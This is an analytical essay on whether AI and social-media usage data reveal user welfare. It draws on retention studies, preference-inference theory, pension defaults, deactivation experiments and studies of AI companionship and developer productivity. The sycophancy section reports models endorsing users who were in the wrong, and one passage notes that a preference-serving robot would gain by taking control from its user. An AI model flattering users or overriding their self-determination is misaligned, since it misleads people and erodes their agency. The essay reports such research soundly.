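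The glass slipper account can also accommodate almost any retention curve. If an early group stays, the model fitted its needs, and if every group leaves, the model never found a fit. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back, which Aubakirova and colleagues interpret as people trying the alternatives and confirming that DeepSeek suited them best. This would be better evidence of satisfaction than unbroken use, since these users would have compared DeepSeek with its rivals. But they may also have returned because of a price cut or a restarted project. To test the account, researchers would need a measure of fit that doesn't come from retention, such as a blind comparison of models on a customer's own tasks.

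Poor retention doesn't necessarily mean low use either. Gemini 2.0 Flash retained few users in any of its groups, yet the same study lists it among the most heavily used models, thanks to its low price and wide distribution. A model can lose most of the people who try it and still process many tokens if new users keep arriving or the few who stay are very active.

OpenRouter could get a better answer by copying the health insurance study and comparing, in any given month, customers choosing a model for the first time with existing customers who do similar work. If the newcomers mostly pick a recent model while existing customers stay with an older one at the same price, inertia probably explains much of the older model's retention. If both groups pick the older model, its retention is better evidence that it suits them. An outage could serve the same purpose as the Tube strike if OpenRouter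 could identify otherwise similar customers whose usual model kept working.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, which put users through something like a forced trial of the new model. Many protested that they missed GPT-4o, often mentioning its warmth and conversational style. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

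The protests show that some people felt strongly about losing GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence that it suited those people better than GPT-5. Most of them had used GPT-5 for no more than a few days. In the web-search experiment, two weeks with Bing changed many people's opinion of it, and more time with GPT-5 might have changed some protesters' minds too. The protesters were also not a random sample of users.

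The 0.1 percent figure suggests that most people adapted to the new models or had never cared much, but it is hard to interpret. Its denominator apparently includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, and paying users had to choose it over a newer default. As with Bing, some people who would have preferred GPT-4o probably never changed the setting. And with 700 million weekly users in 2025, even 0.1 percent would be several hundred thousand people.

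Users who kept selecting GPT-4o are more informative than those who protested in the first week. They could switch to the newer models at any time, they were paying for the service, and many had to override the default, so they probably didn't stay through inattention. But they may have stayed out of either taste or attachment. Some may like a warmer style and would have picked GPT-4o even if both models had been new to them. Others may have grown so used to GPT-4o's manner over a year of conversations that any replacement felt wrong, including one they would have liked just as much had they started with it.

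A test of habit would assign new users at random to one of two models for a month, then have everyone choose between them, with neither as the default. If 60 percent of those who started with the first model chose it, compared with 40 percent of those who started with the second, the 20-point difference would be the effect of which model they started with. Comparing long-standing users with newcomers would be less conclusive, because people who disliked GPT-4o may have already left ChatGPT.

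## Can behaviour alone show that people choose against their own interests?

In the experiment just described, 20 percent of users would choose whichever model they had started with. The result wouldn't show which model was better for those users, or whether any of them had made a mistake. An analyst has to know what a person was trying to achieve before calling their choice a mistake, and usage data only record behaviour.

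### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more data would not solve this problem. They describe a person by her goals and her way of pursuing them. A reward function $R$ represents the goals by giving each action in each situation a value. A planner $p$ turns the goals into behaviour, and includes all her biases and errors. Her behaviour is then

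$$\pi = p(R).$$

Suppose an observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. Any goals at all still fit, because for any $R$ there is some planner that produces $\pi$. In particular, let $-p$ be the planner that treats any goals the way $p$ would treat their opposites, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

For example, a woman who takes an umbrella whenever it looks like rain may want to stay dry and act sensibly to do so. Or she may want to get soaked and always do what is least likely to get her wet. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always acts against her goals, she will say she wants to stay dry.

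The second explanation is absurd, but we can't reject it for being more complicated than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language.

Some even simpler explanations are useless, such as that she wants nothing and happens to behave as she does, or that she wants to do everything she does, exactly when she does it. A realistic account has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, psychologists have found that thinking of an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the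 realistic account is more complex than the useless ones, though they argue for this informally and don't prove it.

This doesn't make it likely that anyone is perfectly mistaken, but it means that our reasons for dismissing the idea come from something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions. They point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

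Their poker example is more realistic. Alice has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that he will win. If we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards, most of us would feel able to say which she wanted, but only because we assume that she could then tell which action leads to which result.

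### Assumptions that break the tie

Even a weak assumption, such as that people pursue their goals better than chance, rules out the explanation that the woman wants to get soaked. But it doesn't rule out the explanation that people want everything they do, including what looks like a mistake. That explanation matters more for usage data, because a company assumes it when it treats all viewing time as time well spent.

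When several explanations fit the same behaviour, revealed preference assumes that people choose what is best for their goals. A common alternative in machine learning is to use the logit formula but treat its random part as error instead of taste. Under this assumption, people make random mistakes but choose the best option more often than any other. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, this fails when mistakes are systematic. If someone stays up too late every night, anyone using the method will conclude that she values staying up.

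A researcher can also assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. This works only if she assumes the right bias. Several economists have tried to make fewer assumptions by looking for choices that are more reliable evidence of preferences than others.

### A pension plan with two defaults

Their proposals are easiest to compare on one case. Until April 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm had to sign up to join its pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3 percent of salary, unless they opted out. Under both rules, it added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary. Goldin and Reck (2018) report in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that 49.1 percent of new employees joined under the first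 rule and 85.9 percent under the second.

If every choice revealed a preference, the first figure would mean that about half of the employees wanted a pension, and the second that a large majority did. If the employees hired before and after the change were similar, and nobody would do the opposite of the default under both rules, then 49.1 percent would join under either rule, 14.1 percent would stay out under either rule, and 36.8 percent would go along with the default.

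In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose counting one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold under all ancillary conditions, their term for features, such as the default, that affect the choice but that a policymaker considers irrelevant to its value. By this criterion, joining is better for the 49.1 percent, staying out is better for the 14.1 percent, and neither is better for the other 36.8 percent.

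Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice. They also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because they don't try to infer anyone's goals. In their view, choices can guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". This view is itself a normative assumption, but they state it openly.

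However, the criterion is inconclusive for people whom the default affects, which is where the firm most needs an answer. Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors know that traffic comes from the right, so nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. On this definition, a mistake is a choice that a person makes while misunderstanding her options and that contradicts her choices under better conditions.

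In the pension case, if the employees who had to sign up had never seen the form, we would disregard their choices and conclude that the 36.8 percent are better off in the plan. If the automatically enrolled employees didn't know that they could leave, we would disregard their choices instead and conclude that the 36.8 percent are better off outside it. Either way, we would need evidence from outside the enrolment figures, such as a test of what employees knew.

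The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices alone can't identify preferences. Bernheim and Rangel also cite them for a more ambitious remedy: work out what options a person thought she had, and treat her choice as a choice among those. Suppose an employee stays out of her firm's pension plan because she wrongly thinks the firm adds nothing to her contributions. Her choice then shows that she prefers her full pay to a pension without the firm's money, but not what she would have chosen had she known that the firm contributes.

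Choices can sometimes reveal a false belief. If a gambler pays extra to bet on heads after a run of tails, she seems to believe that heads is due. But this inference assumes she cares only about winning money, since someone who simply enjoyed betting on heads after a run of tails would do the same. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that recovering what people thought they were choosing is usually beyond economics, neuroscience and psychology.

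### People who ignore the default

Researchers usually see each employee choose only once, so they can't tell who would have chosen differently under the other rule. Goldin and Reck noticed that they can still learn about the people whose choices don't depend on the default. Anyone who goes against the default must belong to this group, if nobody does the opposite of the default on principle. Let $Y_0$ be the share who join when they have to sign up and $Y_1$ the share who join when enrolment is automatic. Among people who ignore the default, the share who choose to join is

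$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)} = \frac{0.491}{0.491 + 0.141} = 77.7\%.$$

Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option whatever the default prefer that option. This gives only a range for the share of all employees who prefer each option, and narrowing the range takes further assumptions about the people who follow the default.

| Assumption about those who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
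|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener to join than those who ignore it | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as those who ignore it and have similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow it because they have little at stake | 69.2% |

The data give some support to the second assumption, because the demographic groups in which more people ignored the default were also keener to join. But if some employees did the opposite of the default, the data would show only that at least 35 percent of all employees prefer to join.

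The method can't detect a mistake that people make under both rules. If some employees stayed out of the plan both times because they gave too little weight to their old age, Goldin and Reck would record a real preference for staying out. They acknowledge this and note that ordinary revealed preference analysis has the same weakness.

They also have to assume that the default doesn't change what people want. That assumption is reasonable for a pension form but not for the experiment with two language models. The formula would imply that the 80 percent of users who ignored their starting model were evenly divided between the two. But a month with a model can change how much a person likes it, as two weeks with Bing did for some Google users, so the remaining 20 percent may have chosen the model they had come to prefer.

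### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Defaults change at a known moment, so researchers can compare choices before and after, but impulse may be present every time someone opens an app. Kleinberg and colleagues address this by making assumptions about how impulse works. In the browsing model behind the example of Ann and Beth, a reflective self wants more after each item with probability $q$, and an impulsive self moves on to the next item automatically with probability $p$, which they call the moreishness of the content.

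Each item the reflective self wants is worth $v$ to her on average, and every item, wanted or not, costs her $W$, the value of what she could have done with the time. On average she sees $1/(1-q)$ items that she wanted and $p/(1-p)$ that she didn't, so her expected engagement $T$ and utility $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She knows how her sessions usually go and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

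Suppose a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. The results below are for $q = 0.5$, $v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Unwanted items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | She stops visiting | | |

Each unwanted item raises engagement by one and lowers utility by $W$. A platform that maximizes engagement will therefore add them until the user gets no net benefit from her visits. If it goes slightly further, she quits, and the company sees its most engaged user leave without warning. This can happen even if the company only wants to please her and treats long sessions as a sign that it has.

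That is the case of the potato chips. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast it with a bowl of salad, which a host can safely refill whenever it is empty. If $p$ is zero, the second term in each formula disappears and

$$S = (v - W)\,T.$$

If all content is also equally valuable per item, the content with the longest sessions is best for the user. With $v = 3$ again, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from two items to five and raises utility from 4 to 10. In the table above, five-item sessions had a utility of only 1.

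The result also holds approximately. If $p$ is at most $a$ for all content, and the value per item is always within $b$ of some $v_0$, then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

$$2b\,T^* + \frac{a(v_0 + b)}{1-a},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length with the best content. For $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.1$, $v_0 = 3$ and $T^* = 5$, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a utility of about 10.

Both conditions matter. Even without impulsiveness, people can spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have given them the information they needed. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement can be a good guide to utility up to a point. If $v$ is $3 + 2p$ in the example, utility rises until sessions reach three items, but engagement keeps rising until about 9.5 items.

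### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to learn about $p$, $q$ and $v$, which it can't determine from session lengths. If a change makes sessions longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. A platform could also introduce autoplay and see which videos gain most. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science, the gossip is probably more moreish.

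Surveys after each session would help too. Beyond a certain session length, Ann's satisfaction would rise with length, because a long session usually means that she kept wanting more. Beth's would fall, because her long sessions consist mostly of items she didn't want.

Apart from the surveys, all of this evidence is behaviour, so behaviour can identify overuse if the model is right. But the model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone might plan to spend her evenings on lectures, watch comedy instead, and be happier for it. Her records would look the same whether her reflective self underrated comedy or her impulsive self overrated it.

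Bernheim and Rangel discuss conflicts between what people choose in advance and what they choose in the moment. One can argue that advance choices are better because temptation doesn't affect them, or that people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone can't show which view is right, and their criterion leaves such cases undecided. Researchers who measure self-control problems in experiments also have to decide which choices to trust.

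### Do recommender systems have a justification?

Recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, rely on these assumptions. On the usual account, a system estimates a user's preferences and then recommends items that are good for her. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) points out that this account is a moral justification as well as a technical description, because it treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare. Khosrowi and Beck call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective".

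Khosrowi and Beck mainly object that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most of it doesn't specify which preferences matter for welfare, and refers only vaguely to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. Khosrowi and Beck therefore doubt that these systems have real information about the preferences that matter.

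This is a stronger criticism than saying that clicks are noisy. A company could reduce the effect of noise by collecting more clicks, but if it hasn't said whether it is trying to satisfy the self that opens the app or the self that keeps scrolling, there is no correct answer for it to estimate. Recommendations also influence the behaviour that companies use as evidence, as the Netflix study showed.

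The criticism applies to the justification that companies and researchers usually give, but it doesn't show that a better one is impossible. Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme to supply one. The pension example suggests a modest version. A company would say which choices it counts and which it disregards, and claim to benefit users only where the choices it counts agree. A company that only claims to predict clicks doesn't need such a justification, but it can't cite its predictions as evidence that it serves its users.

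### The objection from paternalism

If behaviour can't show that a choice is a mistake, someone else has to judge whether it is. That might be an official who disapproves of how people spend their time, or a company that profits from the answer. Many economists stick with revealed preference for this reason, even though they know people make mistakes.

Other researchers had argued that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences shouldn't always obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that such a robot would do best, by its own measure of success, to take control away from her entirely. They see this as a flaw in the measure, which gives no weight to self-determination.

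One reply is that deferring to people's choices isn't always possible. The firm needed some rule for new employees who did nothing, and for 36.8 percent of them that rule determined whether they had a pension. A video site likewise has to put something at the top of the page. Basing a default on an estimate of what most people want doesn't overrule anyone with a strong view, since they can still opt out. This reply doesn't cover stronger measures, such as locking users out after an hour.

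Bernheim and Rangel reply that disregarding a choice requires evidence. An official may not disregard a choice just because she thinks pensions are good for people. She has to show that the person misunderstood the options, and then follow the choices that person made with a correct understanding. They allow a substitute for the person's own choices only when nearly all of those choices are suspect, as with young children or people with severe dementia. The substitute could be the choices of similar people without the impairment. This rules out a lot of meddling, although people can still disagree about what counts as a misunderstanding.

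A third reply is to let the user decide. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that a system suggesting places to go should make no suggestion, or a cautious one, when it is doubtful that the user will benefit. This makes sense for outings, since a bad outing wastes a journey. It is harder to apply to a feed, which has to show something.

In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether letting people choose their own algorithm would make them better off. Schleef first measured participants' preferences, then had them make choices with the help of different algorithms. Participants chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm was designed only to serve the user. This shows that the algorithm affects how well people choose, if the preferences they expressed at the start are the right standard.

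People may also be inconsistent when they choose an algorithm. Someone might pick a calm feed on Sunday and switch back to the addictive one on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel considered resolving conflicts by looking at how people choose between sets of options, but found no reason based on choice alone to give those choices priority. A platform that offers both feeds therefore can't treat the Sunday setting as proof that Monday's was a mistake, though offering both does leave the decision to the user.

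## How far do use and welfare diverge in experiments?

Experimenters can pay people to stop using a product, then measure how much money people want in return and how they fare without it, neither of which usage logs record. Economists have done this mostly with social media. For language models, the evidence comes from surveys, short conversations with altered models, and trials that measure how long people take to complete work tasks.

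### Paying people to stop

Because a free service has no price, economists measure its value by the smallest payment a user would accept to give it up, called her willingness to accept. A user who expects to receive whatever she asks for has a reason to exaggerate. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, introduced in 1964, removes that reason. Each participant states her lowest acceptable payment, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offer and gives up the service. Otherwise she keeps the service and receives no payment.

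Suppose a month of Instagram is worth \$30 to a student. If she says \$50 and the offer is \$40, she misses a deal that would have left her \$10 better off. If she says \$20 and the offer is \$25, she has to sell for \$5 less than the month is worth to her. Her answer affects whether she sells but not how much she gets, so she does best by telling the truth. But small errors cost her little. If every offer between \$0 and \$100 is equally likely, saying \$50 loses her only \$2 on average, so she has no reason to lie but only a weak incentive to think carefully about her answer.

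A simpler method is to offer each person one random amount of money to give up a service and record whether they accept. The share who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average valuation. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) used such choices to value popular digital goods, and in some experiments participants actually had to give up the service. Slides published by the British statistics centre ESCoE (2025) give a median valuation of \$37.76 a month for Facebook, with an uncertainty range of \$27 to \$52.

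### What a month of AI is worth

The \$98 a month that Caoui used to convert Arena votes into dollars comes from the same line of research. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained \$97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with about \$7 billion in revenue for the main companies. Collis's slides, published by the Canadian business school Ivey, give the demand curve and show the total as 82.3 million users times \$98 times 12 months.

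| Payment offered for a month without AI tools | Share of users who would rather keep them |
|---|---|
| \$1 | 56% |
| \$3 | 51% |
| \$7 | 47% |
| \$20 | 42% |
| \$55 | 28% |
| \$150 | 28% |
| \$400 | 12% |

Joining these points with straight lines and stopping at \$400 gives an area of about \$98. Half of that area lies between \$150 and \$400, where the curve has no other points, so the average depends heavily on a minority of users who want hundreds of dollars. The median user would give up AI for a month for little more than \$3.

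*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the \$98 average to a July 2025 survey and reports that it had risen to \$124.50 by March 2026. The median rose from \$3.39 to \$11.48. The number of users also grew, and the estimated annual surplus rose from \$116 billion to \$172 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the surplus had reached \$183 billion by July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

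These surveys asked people whether they would give up AI, but nobody had to do so. People often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures may also be too low, because 12 percent of users refused even the highest offer of \$500 and the calculation counts nothing above that amount.

The question also covered all AI tools at once, so we can learn little from the answers about how much better one model is than another. In the web-search experiment, the typical Chrome user wanted only a few dollars to switch to Bing, but would presumably have wanted much more to go without any search engine.

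Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out side effects such as addiction and lost expertise. Respondents could report only what they believed AI did for them, and they considered giving it up while their classmates and colleagues kept it. These last two limits matter for the experiments below.

### Deactivating Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for \$102, and paid a random group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. The people who deactivated knew less about the news but were less politically polarized. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations,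 enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. After the trial, they used Facebook less than the control group did and wanted less money to give it up again.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of participants \$150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest \$25 to stay off for the first week only. Because both groups deactivated, knowing they were in a deactivation study was less likely to affect one group's answers more than the other's. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

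Six weeks without Facebook improved this emotional index by 0.060 standard deviations more than one week did. For Instagram the difference was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes tested. Psychological interventions improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Meta, which owns both platforms, helped to run the study but could not block publication.

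Phone data showed that people spent all of the time freed from Instagram, and most of the time freed from Facebook, on other apps. The trial therefore mainly compares using these platforms with using other apps, and a month spent mostly offline might have had a larger effect. It also included only people willing to quit for \$25 a week, so it provides little evidence about those most attached to the platforms.

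Someone who wants \$100 to leave Facebook but feels slightly better without it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may use it to follow the news or hear about local events, and a mood index would miss those losses. But the fall in valuations after the 2020 paper's trial suggests that some users had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or that a month away had weakened a habit.

### From 22 minutes a day to 31 percent

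In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people are aware of scrolling more than they intended. They used an app to record the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as habit, where use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. They ran a separate experiment for each part.

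To measure habit, the researchers spent three weeks paying a randomly chosen group \$2.50 for every hour participants cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional, but 78 percent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the final weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people would have given up \$4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they never regretted their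 use.

The researchers' estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use combines the two results. Limits remove 22 minutes of use directly, and lower use now also weakens the habit later. The payment experiment gives a rough idea of how much this adds. If its after-effects kept shrinking at the rate seen between the last two periods, from 19 minutes to 12, then a lasting cut of 22 minutes would eventually grow to about

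$$22 \times \left(1 + \frac{19/56}{1 - 12/19}\right) \approx 42 \text{ minutes a day}.$$

The full model, which also accounts for how people anticipate their future habits, attributes 48 minutes, or 31 percent of normal use, to self-control problems. This estimate assumes that the limits removed those problems completely. If they didn't, the true figure would be higher.

The 22-minute reduction is much better established than the 48-minute one, which nobody observed. If weaker habits amplify the effect of limits, the effect should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people lost some motivation, which is possible. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Calling the extra time a self-control problem also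 assumes that people's plans are a better guide to their interests than what they do in the moment, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume about the reflective self.

The average also hides large differences between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It estimates the resulting loss at \$4.62 per person over three weeks, or about \$20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from \$50 billion to over \$300 billion a year. By these estimates, people overuse social media but still gain a lot from it.

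### Quitting alone and quitting together

Those surplus estimates assume that everyone else keeps using the platform. A student who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes that her friends share there, so she would want to be paid to quit. She would miss less if all her friends quit too.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two situations in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, they first asked what students would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then asked the same question, assuming that all the other participants at the student's university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves.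 They told students that this mass deactivation would go ahead if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the university.

| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She quits and others stay | Wants \$55 | Wants \$47 |
| She quits after the others have been asked to | Wants \$39 | Wants \$37 |
| All participants quit, including her | Would pay \$24 | Would pay \$6 |

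If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, then using TikTok on a campus where others use it is worth −\$24 to the average user. Quitting alone is \$55 worse than that, or −\$79. She stays because being on TikTok is better than being the only one who isn't, although she would prefer that nobody was. In general, if $u(0,X)$ is the utility of a non-user when a share $X$ of other people use the product,

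$$\text{value of keeping access} = \text{value of the product existing} - u(0,X).$$

Economists usually set $u(0,X)$ to zero. When it is negative, the more unpleasant it is to be left out, the more valuable the product looks by the usual measure. A company could therefore raise its measured consumer surplus by making life worse for people who don't use its product.

Students might have been willing to pay because they dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which have little social component, and students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 76 percent of the Instagram users who wished the platform did not exist gave fear of missing out as their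 main reason for staying, compared with 40 percent for TikTok.

The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and on average they thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had a 45 percent chance of happening. The results also depended on the question asked. About 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to quit, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 percent.

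Australia's ban on social media for younger teenagers is an attempt to make them quit together. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied, while two thirds would have had to comply before teenagers thought complying was worthwhile. Those who obey a ban that most people ignore are in the same position as the student who quits alone.

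### Advice that takes the user's side

People who want to quit TikTok together know that something is wrong, but a chatbot user may be pleased with an answer that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or good advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for this fault in 2025. They tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models told the writer otherwise 51 percent of the time on average.

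The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. The researchers made the model either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

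| Effect of the sycophantic model, relative to the other | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two models by ratings or expected return visits would pick the one that left people less willing to make up with a friend or partner.

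Willingness to apologize is an imperfect measure of welfare. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had judged that the user was wrong, so an apology was probably due. In the live conversations, only the participant's account was available, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiment also compared two models, so the less agreeable model may have caused part of the gap by persuading people to apologize. Participants reported their intentions right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. The evidence that people reward agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that agreement left them worse off.

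### Do people want AI companionship more than they like it?

One conversation can't show whether people tire of a flattering or affectionate model. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing after he has stopped enjoying it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a separation in a trial where 2,028 British adults talked to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

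The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, by adjusting its internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each participant to one version.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Participants' reported sadness at ending the conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones. Averaged over the month, sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Participants also became less likely to feel that the model understood them. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological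 or social health.

Liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, but not far. Only about half of the narrowing of the engagement gap came from people finding the warm versions less engaging over time, and the rest came from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Even at the end, participants found the warm versions somewhat more engaging. The increase in sadness came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The trial also required participants to talk to the model every day, so it measured their feelings about use and their intentions for the future, but not whether they would have kept coming back unprompted.

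Moderately warm versions scored highest on both appeal and attachment, ahead of the warmest versions. Ratings of helpfulness were about the same for warm and cold versions and didn't change over the month. A company would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth if it asked users after one session how engaging the model was, but not if it asked how helpful the model was.

### Developers who thought they were faster

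Helpfulness ratings can also be wrong, because people may not know whether a tool helped. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found an example in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

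Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR studied few developers, all working on code they knew well, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. But their mistaken belief matters when inferring value from usage, because they had good reason to care about their time and still misjudged how AI affected it by a wide margin.

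AI improved quickly after that, and METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported the results in February 2026. For ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

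Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for \$50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for one in three and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves about 17 percent of her time overall, but if she holds back all the tasks where it helps, the trial will show no saving. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much.

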